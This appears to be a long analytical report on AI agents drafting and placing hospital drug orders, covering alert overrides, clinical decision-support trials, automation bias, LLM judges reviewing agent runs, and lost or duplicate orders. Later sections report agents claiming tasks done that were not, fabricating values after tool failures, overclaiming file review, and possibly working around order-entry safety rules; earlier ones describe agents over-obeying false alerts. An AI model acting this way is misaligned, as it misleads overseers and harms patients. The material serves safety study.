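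Hospitals could ask for evidence of action as well as a reason for an override. If an agent overrides an interaction alert because staff "will monitor" the patient's potassium, the record should contain an order for a potassium test on a suitable date. Ordinary software can check for that order. The same rule would be useful for doctors, though following it would take them more time than it would take an agent.

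An agent could also make the opposite mistake and obey alerts that a good clinician would dismiss. In the worked example, an agent that obeyed every alert would stop all 80 dangerous orders it was warned about, but would also change or withdraw 990 safe ones. In Nanji's study, reviewers judged 82% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts appropriate. The NHS model tended to treat two strengths of the same drug as a mistake. An agent that did the same could obey a duplicate-drug alert and cancel one of two ramipril tablets that together make up a patient's dose, leaving the patient on too little.

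Obeying an alert can also make its consequences harder to see. A doctor who met the block in Strom's trial knew that the patient had not received the drug and could call the pharmacy. An agent might drop the order and move on, and the delay in treatment could last until somebody asked why the patient was not on an antibiotic.

Whether an agent more often lets dangerous orders through or withholds necessary ones probably depends as much on its instructions as on the model. "Never override a safety alert" makes withholding necessary orders more likely, while "resolve alerts before submitting" could make either error more likely. It would be safer for the agent to collect the facts relevant to the alert and for a person to decide, with a time limit for urgent drugs. This would bring back some of the interruptions that agents are supposed to remove. A hospital that wants the agent to decide alone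 should count both types of error, because an agent can reduce either one by making more of the other.

All of this is inference from how alerts and agents work. The clinical studies that follow tested the reverse arrangement, in which a language model raised the alerts and people decided how to respond.

### Language models that raise the alerts

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a tool called AI Consult. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review notes, tests, diagnoses and drugs as the clinician enters them during a visit, and it can raise concerns that nobody has written a rule for. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and possibly surgery.

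*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda tried to avoid the usual problems with alerts. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to view, and a red pop-up marks a serious one that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for missing details in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts. Because of another fault, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check, which could produce another red alert before the clinician had finished typing.

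Penda gave the tool to 57 randomly chosen clinicians, while 49 colleagues worked without it. The model also reviewed the second group's visits but didn't show those clinicians its alerts, which allowed a comparison. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians, and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who did not.

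Independent physicians who read the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool. In the first month, before the coaching, that group had only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the tool and the campaign. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors and chose the reviewing physicians, who often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

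The alert colours were informative. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. The red figure is far above the 7.5% in the worked example, mainly because errors were so common. The published effect sizes imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, so a red alert raised the probability only moderately. A third of green visits also contained an error, so an agent or doctor who took the green tick as clearance would often be wrong.

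In a separate trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and analyzed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference could have been chance (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans again scored better, but correct antibiotic use did not improve measurably. As in Boston and in the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, clinicians'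 practice improved more clearly than patients' health.

The trial also recorded what happened after 1,000 red alerts.

| Expert panel's finding | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
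| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's response justified | 28.4% |

Clinicians ignored these alerts far less often than hospital doctors override interaction warnings. The panel approved of nearly all the advice but considered most of the clinicians' responses to it unjustified, so more accurate alerts were not enough to ensure good decisions. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect.

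*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the tool's earlier version and found more dangerous advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). Of those harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in their first notes. Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the same version had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some, so the two teams probably used different standards for harm or reviewed different kinds of visit.

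A study in Nigeria is a reason for caution about results based on reading notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each of 660 patient visits, received comments from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician then saw the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

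The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which moved testing and prescribing away from the physician's choices about as often as towards them. The health workers had been told to adopt only the advice they agreed with, and they followed about a third of it. But they were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

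## Human and automated review of AI-drafted orders

A doctor who approves an agent's draft orders has to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The health workers in Nigeria did this only slightly better than chance. Doctors have more training than those workers, and Oracle's product depends on them to catch the agent's mistakes. Oracle describes its drafts as easy to review and approve, but the errors in an easily approved draft can still be hard to see.

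### Two ways to trust a computer too much

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice. The resident would make this error by canceling enoxaparin for the man with pneumonia because of a false allergy alert. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it. The resident would make this error if the man were already taking another anticoagulant and the resident assumed enoxaparin was safe because no alert appeared.

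In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each scenario listed three or eight drugs, one of which was clearly unsafe for that patient. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time.

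In three scenarios the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In three others it flagged the unsafe drug. In the last three it flagged a safe drug instead of the unsafe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

| Alerts | Missed the unsafe order | Left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
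| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Students missed far more unsafe orders when the alerts failed than when they had no alerts. They also left out a safe drug in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios with a false alert, although the reference would have shown it was safe.

The same figures are also a good argument for decision support. Even if the software worked correctly in only about 41% of cases and failed in the rest, students would miss no more unsafe orders than they did without it (0.41 × 8.3% + 0.59 × 77.8% ≈ 49%). This rough calculation ignores the safe drugs they left out and assumes they would trust unreliable software just as much, which is unlikely. But it shows that automation bias can be strong even when the software does more good than harm.

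Neither a longer drug list nor an interruption measurably worsened automation bias. Many wrong-patient orders follow interruptions, but in this study the half-finished order stayed on the students' screen, which probably helped them resume. The students were inexperienced and no real patient was at risk, so the percentages don't apply to practising doctors.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they still often are. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the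 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

According to Lyell and colleagues, attempts to reduce automation bias had had little success by 2017, whether they involved training people about it, letting them experience failures or prompting them to verify. In earlier experiments, some people looked up all the information they needed and still accepted the wrong answer. A hospital therefore can't assume that an instruction to "review carefully" will fix the problem.

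### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested practising doctors on a task closer to approving orders. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
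- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which were faulty. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and on average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

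Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. Those edits would have falsely reassured a hospital that treated editing as proof of careful review.

With both messages and orders, a busy doctor receives a fluent draft that is usually right. But an order has only a few fields to check, and a pharmacist and a nurse will usually see it before the patient gets the drug. A misspelled drug name also matters less when the drug comes from a coded list. The drafts about the clot and the child are more like errors in orders, because they read well but left out the urgent action the patient needed, as a set of sepsis orders might leave out blood cultures.

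A draft's source probably matters more than its format. When Oracle's agent drafts an order that a doctor has just spoken, the doctor already has a plan to compare it with. When an agent drafts a reply or an order from an incoming message, the doctor may read the agent's plan before forming one. Biro's doctors were also reviewing drafts without having first stated a plan, so their results apply better to orders an agent proposes than to orders it transcribes.

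Even a spoken order can leave out details. In an example conversation from the competition that Corbeil and colleagues described, a doctor puts a patient with worsening heart failure on 40 mg of Lasix (furosemide) a day but doesn't say whether to give it by mouth or into a vein. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes software that asks the doctor a clarifying question when an order is too vague. Its instructions require a drug name, a dose, and a "frequency/route", so the Lasix order would pass if frequency alone is enough. The software also looks for orders that the conversation implied but the draft lacks, which could help catch errors that a reviewer is likely to miss.

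A trial in a children's emergency department suggests that doctors catch unsupported additions in AI drafts more often than wrongly expanded abbreviations. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 153 children were randomly assigned to have their discharge documents prepared from the usual template or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations.

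A doctor may notice an invented symptom because they don't remember it, but may miss a wrongly expanded abbreviation that fits the sentence. Drug orders carry the same risk, since "MS" can mean morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. None of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records was serious, but with only 58 AI-drafted cases, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 5%.

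Links to sources can help a reviewer, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, read an AI answer with citations, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

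In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so some may have found a citation supportive because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Still, a link to a real guideline could make a doctor less likely to question an order like the NHS model's order to restart a frail patient's heart drugs.

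There is also evidence that doctors can review AI advice well. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors saw AI recommendations that included tests and referrals. Their adherence to recommended practice rose to 70.0%. They often adopted only some of the suggestions, and very few of their changes were harmful. But they relied on the AI most for hospital and specialist cases outside their usual work, where they were probably least able to recognize its mistakes.

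Careful review also takes time. In a pilot study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the content in 24 AI-drafted reports but did not report significant time savings. They were responsible for the reports, so they still had to check everything in them. If that holds for orders, the easiest way for a doctor to save time is to check less, which makes review a weaker safeguard.

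### How many errors get through

The number of wrong orders that pass review depends on three quantities:

**errors released = orders × error rate × (1 − share caught)**

The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Less accurate agent | More accurate agent | More accurate agent, ten times the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft orders | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 50 | 500 |
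| Share caught | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Errors released | 40 | 30 | 300 |

The more accurate agent makes a quarter as many errors, but reviewers catch a smaller share of them, so the number that get past review falls only from 40 to 30. If the agent writes ten times as many orders, 300 errors get past review.

Reviewers may become less vigilant as errors become rare. A doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day would see a wrong one about every two and a half days at a 2% error rate, but only every ten days at 0.5%. Between errors, a careful check leads to the same approval as a quick glance. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation made automation bias worse. Biro's team suspected a similar effect contributed to their results, and 4 of their 18 drafts were wrong, a far higher rate than in either example.

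The fall from 80% to 40% is an assumption, and the real effect could be smaller. A more accurate agent can be safer per order even with poor review. At a 0.5% error rate, this agent would release more errors per 10,000 orders than the less accurate one only if reviewers caught less than 20% of its errors.

Higher volume is a separate danger because software can produce drafts much faster than people can check them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a New York health system that generated AI drafts for every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply. The 75 staff members in the study used 19.4% of the drafts. An agent that drafts every test or drug that might be useful could similarly burden its reviewers.

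A count of rejected drafts, like the retract-and-reorder measure, leaves out the errors nobody notices. Suppose doctors correctly reject 100 of 10,000 drafts. That 1% rejection rate could mean they caught 80% of 125 errors and missed 25, or caught 40% of 250 errors and missed 150. Doctors' agreement with the AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah is hard to interpret for the same reason. A hospital could measure the share of errors doctors catch by planting known errors among the drafts and blocking those orders from taking effect if a doctor approves them.

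### A second model as the reviewer

A second language model, often called a judge, can also review the agent's work. Ghafouri tested this in November 2026 by planting errors in correct runs. A run is the whole sequence of a task, including the agent's requests to the record, the record's responses and the agent's final answer.

The runs came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for a simulated health record, plus 15 added tasks on replacing potassium or magnesium. Ghafouri selected 193 runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. She then made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error from eight types. For one type, she deleted the blood test that should come before an order but left the order in place. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

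The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals it flags. If a judge flags 90 of 100 faulty runs and 60 of their 100 originals, its score is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A judge that flags everything catches every error but scores zero, because it also flags every correct original.

Judges that saw only the task and the final answer were useless by this measure. When Ghafouri asked them for an overall verdict on correctness and safety, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. The table shows the results when she instead asked them to examine each step.

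| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the fault | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Agent's requests as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Record's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

If an agent skips a potassium test but still reports "replacement ordered", its final answer is the same as in the correct run, so no judge could detect the skipped test from the answer alone. Even when the fault changed the answer, the judge had nothing to compare it with. Showing the judge the record's actual responses raised overall discrimination by 0.39 compared with showing the agent's requests alone.

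Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it lowered discrimination for misreported clinical values by 0.18, plausibly because the reasoning made the wrong value look justified, much as citations may have done for Chanda's doctors. A person or model reviewing a draft should therefore see the laboratory result itself as well as the agent's account of it.

### Combining judges with fixed rules

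Fixed rules and language models missed different errors. The next table compares the rule-based checker with the majority verdict of the six judges when they saw the full run.

| Planted fault | Faulty runs | Caught by the checker | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
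| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but not done | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%. The benchmark's grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check. It also relies on reference answers, which a hospital would not have for a real patient.

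For every type of fault except misreported values, either the checker or the majority of judges caught every case. The 3% that got past both must therefore all be misreported values, about 12 runs or one in five of that type. Such an error could mislead a doctor who approves a potassium order after reading the agent's summary instead of the laboratory result. Ghafouri also looked at 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge had written that the reported value contradicted the record.

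The 97% figure has no corresponding false-alarm rate. Ghafouri chose the correct runs partly because they passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. In a hospital, the same rules might flag many reasonable orders.

The test was also easier than real ordering because each faulty run had a single planted error, the tasks were short, and all of them used one simulated record. Of the 34 correct runs that ordered a drug, 32 followed a script based on the benchmark's solutions, so the study provides little evidence about the drug orders agents write themselves. Ghafouri used rules to rate each error's potential harm, and no clinicians reviewed the ratings.

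None of the six judges was a frontier model, and a stronger model might catch more. Tuning a model for medicine does not guarantee that it will catch more. Google's medically tuned model, MedGemma, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

As with drug alerts, most of a judge's warnings would be false if errors were rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. For 10,000 orders with 100 errors, the judge would give about 85 real warnings and 255 false ones. If doctors obeyed the false warnings as often as Lyell's students did, they would withdraw roughly 160 appropriate orders. If they dismissed warnings as often as they override drug-interaction alerts, most of the 85 detected errors would go through.

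The wording of an AI reviewer's instructions can matter a great deal. *One note in three* describes a check of AI-written notes in which changing only the reviewers' instructions moved the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In Ghafouri's study, different instructions changed discrimination by at most 0.10. The results may differ because deciding whether a note is misleading takes more judgment than spotting a tenfold dose. A hospital should test the exact instructions it plans to use, and test again if it changes them.

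### Adding reviewers who miss the same errors

A second reviewer helps most when it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors and two reviewers each catch 80%. If their misses are unrelated, 8 errors get through, but if they miss exactly the same errors, 40 get through, as many as with one reviewer. Ghafouri found that combining all six judges raised discrimination only from 0.81 to 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. The rule-based checker added more because it works differently.

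A model's review can also affect how carefully a doctor checks the drafts. Suppose a model catches 80% of the 200 errors before a doctor sees the drafts. If the doctor still catches 80% of the remaining 40, 8 get through. If the doctor relaxes because the model found nothing wrong and catches only 40%, 24 get through, which is still better than the 40 that would get past a careful doctor working alone. But if the model caught only half of the errors, the relaxed doctor would let 60 through, and adding the model would have made patients less safe.

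These figures are hypothetical too, but Lyell's results make the drop in the doctor's vigilance plausible. A hospital could limit the drop by running the model's check after the doctor has decided and showing the doctor only the warnings. The doctor then couldn't rely on a clean result while reading the draft. Doctors would still learn that a check follows, so the hospital would need to measure whether they keep catching errors themselves.

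## Workarounds and orders that never arrive

An order can pass every review and still fail because nobody receives it. In *Computerized prescriber order entry–related patient safety reports*, Amato, Salazar and colleagues (2017) examined 2,522 reports of medication errors made during ordering at six American sites. Two pharmacists judged that 1,308 (51.9%) were related to computerized ordering. The most common problems were orders that did not reach the intended location, wrong doses and duplicate orders. The most common effects on patients were a late drug, a possible double supply and too high a dose.

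"Related" is a broad term here. According to Amato and colleagues, the software actively contributed to 171 of the errors (13.1%) and did not cause the other 1,137, though a better system might have prevented them. The reports also don't measure how often orders go missing, because staff can report only the errors they notice.

### The unknown queue

Signing an order and delivering it are separate steps. Signing saves the order in the patient's record. The software then sends it to a department's work list based on the type of order and the chosen location. If delivery fails, the record still shows a signed order, so the doctor has no reason to suspect a problem.

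This happened on a large scale at a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Spokane, Washington, which switched to a new EHR from Cerner (since bought by Oracle) on 24 October 2020. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the VA's inspector general, explains how. A doctor ordering a follow-up visit had to pick a location from a drop-down list. Cerner had matched each type of order to certain locations, but the list also included unmatched ones. If the doctor picked one of those, the software accepted the order as successful but moved it to a holding list called the unknown queue, and the clinic never saw it.

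Four days after the launch, a radiology technician reported missing orders when patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's staff found over 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue, 8,531 of them for radiology. The hospital's staff could not list the orders in the queue themselves until March 2022. Before then, a Cerner employee sent them a daily report, and they cancelled and re-entered each order by hand.

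VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 cases in which the delay harmed a patient: 2 major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless man at risk of suicide, but nobody booked it. Six weeks after the first appointment, he called a crisis line from a park with a plan to kill himself, and a hospital admitted him. Another patient, who had uncontrolled diabetes, waited 14 months for an appointment. The inspectors did not independently verify the VA's figures.

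The software did not warn doctors because it treated the order as delivered. Cerner did not tell the hospital staff who would use the system about the queue, although its customers had discussed it on a user forum since at least 2014. Cerner later produced a document stating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader, speaking to the inspectors, denied knowing about it before the launch.

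The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report and blamed unfilled orders mainly on human error, such as mistakes in data entry. But the VA's previous EHR alerted doctors to invalid orders and didn't let them sign, so a doctor who made the same mistake could have fixed it in a few seconds.

Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added an alert in February 2022. In June 2022 a VA official told the inspectors that the queue held an average of 28 orders. The inspectors had checked that morning and found 522 across six medical centers. According to the deputy secretary, local leaders still opposed removing the queue, which is understandable because undeliverable orders have to go somewhere and a list at least lets someone find them. The inspectors' recommendation to improve the handling of the queue was closed as implemented in February 2023.

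Patients and a technician exposed the problem in Spokane because they expected scans that did not happen. If an agent releases a direct order, the doctor may not know the order exists and so would not notice that the result is missing. But an agent could also make such failures rarer by checking the status of every order each hour, which no doctor has time to do. Both points are inferences, and the second depends on the agent being able to see where an order went.

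### Orders that arrive twice

AHRQ's review had already noted that duplicate orders can increase after computerization while other errors fall. In two intensive care units at a 400-bed teaching hospital in the northeastern United States, duplicate orders rose from 48 in 4,147 patient-days before computerized ordering to 167 in 4,013 afterwards, or from about 12 to 42 per 1,000 patient-days, even though the system had alerts for duplicates. *The effect of electronic medical record system use on communication* also found more duplicate prescriptions after a switch to electronic records, but fewer wrong doses and fewer requests for clarification.

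Some of the intensive care duplicates came from two people ordering the same drug within minutes of each other during a round. Others clustered around shift changes or came from order sets with drugs already ticked. The alerts missed some true duplicates and produced many false alarms, and existing orders were hard to review on the screen.

An agent adds another writer to this group. If it drafts enoxaparin from the admission note while the resident orders the same drug from an order set, the man with pneumonia can get two injections even if each order is right by itself. The agent can reduce this risk by fetching the active orders just before it writes, but it will miss an order that someone else signs a few seconds later.

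### Why people work around safety checks

Workarounds are often a response to software that doesn't fit the job. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used barcode scanning at five hospitals. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analyzed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

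Nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, clipboards and belt rings. Some scanned one packet twice instead of scanning two packets, so the scanner would not detect a second tablet of a different strength. Others recorded a dose as given before the patient had swallowed it. The reasons were mostly ordinary, such as dead batteries, wet or chewed wristbands, and computer carts that did not fit through the door. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it. If the pharmacy sent two 20 mg tablets for a 40 mg dose, the scanner might accept only a 40 mg tablet.

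In the month of records, nurses overrode the scanner for 10.3% of the drugs they charted and for 4.2% of the patients. These figures do not measure how often errors happened, and many overrides were probably harmless. Scanning also did a lot of good. Over a year at the four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were about to do, nearly 4 for every 1,000 scans of a drug or patient. Koppel and colleagues concluded that repeating the rules may not reduce workarounds, and that following a policy should be easier than getting around it. Nurses still use similar workarounds. *I know I shouldn't but …* describes some who memorized the drugs they were due to give, or worked from a printout, because the computer cart stayed in the corridor.

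### Getting unsafe orders through

Doctors have their own ways around an ordering system. In *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors*, Schiff, Amato and colleagues (2015) turned past error reports into test orders and asked experienced users, mostly doctors, to enter them for test patients. The users knew the orders were wrong. Across 13 ordering systems, they placed 298 of 375 orders (79.5%). More than half of the orders went through without any warning, either easily or with a minor workaround.

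| Test order | Result |
|---|---|
| Insulin, 60 mL instead of 60 units | Accepted in 75.0% of attempts |
| Pioglitazone for a patient with heart failure, who should not take it | Accepted in 87.5% |
| Levothyroxine, 1,000 times the intended dose | No specific warning in 37.5% |
| Complicated but correct orders, such as a dose that changes from day to day | Users had difficulty in 55.6% |

The last row helps explain the others. When software makes a legitimate order difficult, doctors learn workarounds, and they can also use them to place unsafe orders.

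Slight, Eguale and colleagues describe how users got around safeguards in *The Vulnerabilities of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*. One system listed levothyroxine with its usual dose, 100 micrograms, which made a wrong unit hard to choose, but the tester selected "other", typed 100 and picked milligrams. Some doctors had a good reason to prescribe different morning and evening doses of a diabetes drug, but the system warned them about a duplicate. They avoided the warning by ordering one dose under the brand name and the other under the generic name. In another system, an upgrade had accidentally turned off every alert six months earlier, and nobody had noticed until the test.

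These tests took place in 2011 and 2012, and no pharmacist reviewed the orders. Testers often ignored well-timed warnings because they assumed a pharmacist would catch the error. The success rate therefore measures how well the software blocked unsafe orders, not how many would have reached a patient.

An agent could use the same workarounds unintentionally. If the dose field rejects its order, it may try free text, a different formulation or the brand name until something works. A doctor has to be fairly determined to do this, but an agent can try ten versions in seconds. Hospitals could let the agent correct and resend an order rejected for its format, but require it to stop and ask a person when a safety rule blocks the order. They should also log the rejected attempts, because the final order may look normal.

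### When the reply gets lost

An agent may send the enoxaparin order and get a timeout, a message that no reply came in time. The EHR may or may not have saved the order before the connection failed, and the timeout message is the same either way. The man may get two doses a day if the agent resends an order that was saved, and he gets none if it gives up on one that wasn't.

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with eight small open-weight models in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*. The original MedAgentBench checks what an agent tries to write without saving it. The researchers adapted its tasks so that the entry is saved and the record is inspected afterwards. They also introduced faults such as timeouts, outdated results and data from another patient. When a fault was present, the models failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the time on tasks they could otherwise complete.

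In 60 runs, the record saved the entry but the agent got a timeout. One model, Qwen3-8B, created 5 duplicates when it decided whether to retry and 51 when its software retried automatically. Automatic retries are a common and sensible way to handle lost connections when reading data, but they are dangerous when writing orders.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a remedy, MedGuard, which sits between the agent and the record. For a write, it works as follows:

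1. Before the agent writes, MedGuard looks for equivalent entries in the patient's record.
2. If the reply is unclear, it looks again and compares the two lists.
3. If there is exactly one new entry, it treats the write as complete.
4. If there is none, it tries once more.
5. If there are several, or the check fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved.

With MedGuard, none of the models created a duplicate in these 60 runs. Written instructions worked less well in a follow-up test, where GPT-OSS-20B handled 70.0% of faults correctly without help, 69.4% with a checklist for verifying its work, and 92.2% with MedGuard, which also checks what the agent reads.

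The method assumes that nobody else is writing to the record and that new entries appear immediately. When the researchers briefly hid the saved entry from the check, all four models they tested failed all 60 runs, because MedGuard writes again when it finds no new entry. When another program added an equivalent entry at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 60 of 120 runs. This weakness matters on wards, where many others write to the same record, as the duplicates in intensive care show.

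MedGuard also made some results worse. On one set of tasks, Qwen3.5's forbidden changes to the record fell from 12 to zero with MedGuard, but its successes also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the model kept sending invalid requests and often never made the required entry.

### Tasks reported as done

An agent can also report an order as placed when the record contains no such order. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, it accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly reported when they had finished. Some agents claimed success after only reading data. Reasoning models were no safer, and one tended to use its written reasoning to justify the claim of completion without checking it.

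Agents are much more honest when the software reports a failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a missing value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. Almost all of the variation depended on whether the tool's reply stated that it had failed. Adding one sentence that gave the agent a way to report a failure cut the dishonest answers by about 90%. The unknown queue gave doctors a success message when delivery had failed. An agent in that system would probably have reported the order as sent, and would have had no evidence that it wasn't delivered.

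An agent might also fill a required field with a specific, persuasive reason that nothing in the record supports. For about three-quarters of the drug overrides in Koppel's records, the only explanation was that the barcode would not scan, which is vague but does show that the cause is unknown. It would be safer to let the agent enter "unknown" and to send any order with that answer to a person.

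An agent's claim to have reviewed records carefully needs the same caution. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. None of these three studies tested drug orders, so their percentages don't predict how often a clinical agent would do this. But they are a good reason to check the log of opened files when an agent says it has read all of a patient's outside letters.

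### Confirming that an order arrived

The simplest check is to read the record back after writing and compare the saved order with the intended one. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) adds that when a reply is unclear, agents should allow for any known delay before concluding that an entry is missing, and ask a person if the outcome is still uncertain.

It also recommends idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a unique label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it resends the request. A system that supports these keys carries out the request only once. In *UndoBench* (2026), the receiving system removed duplicates in all 12 test workflows, and no duplicates got through in 960 runs. Keys are more reliable than having the agent search for its own order, but only if the receiving system supports them. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, only one of four simulated services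 supported keys, and the others ignored them. Keys also can't stop a doctor and an agent from ordering the same drug, because their requests would have different keys.

Reading the record back would not have exposed the unknown queue, because the signed order was in the record. To catch that failure, the department that has to act must confirm that it has the order. The table shows what each check would find if the enoxaparin order went wrong in different ways, inferred from how the failures arise.

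| What happened | Reading the record back | Confirmation from the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| The EHR never saved the order | Finds no order | Never comes |
| The EHR saved it, but the reply got lost | Finds one order, so the agent doesn't retry | Comes as usual |
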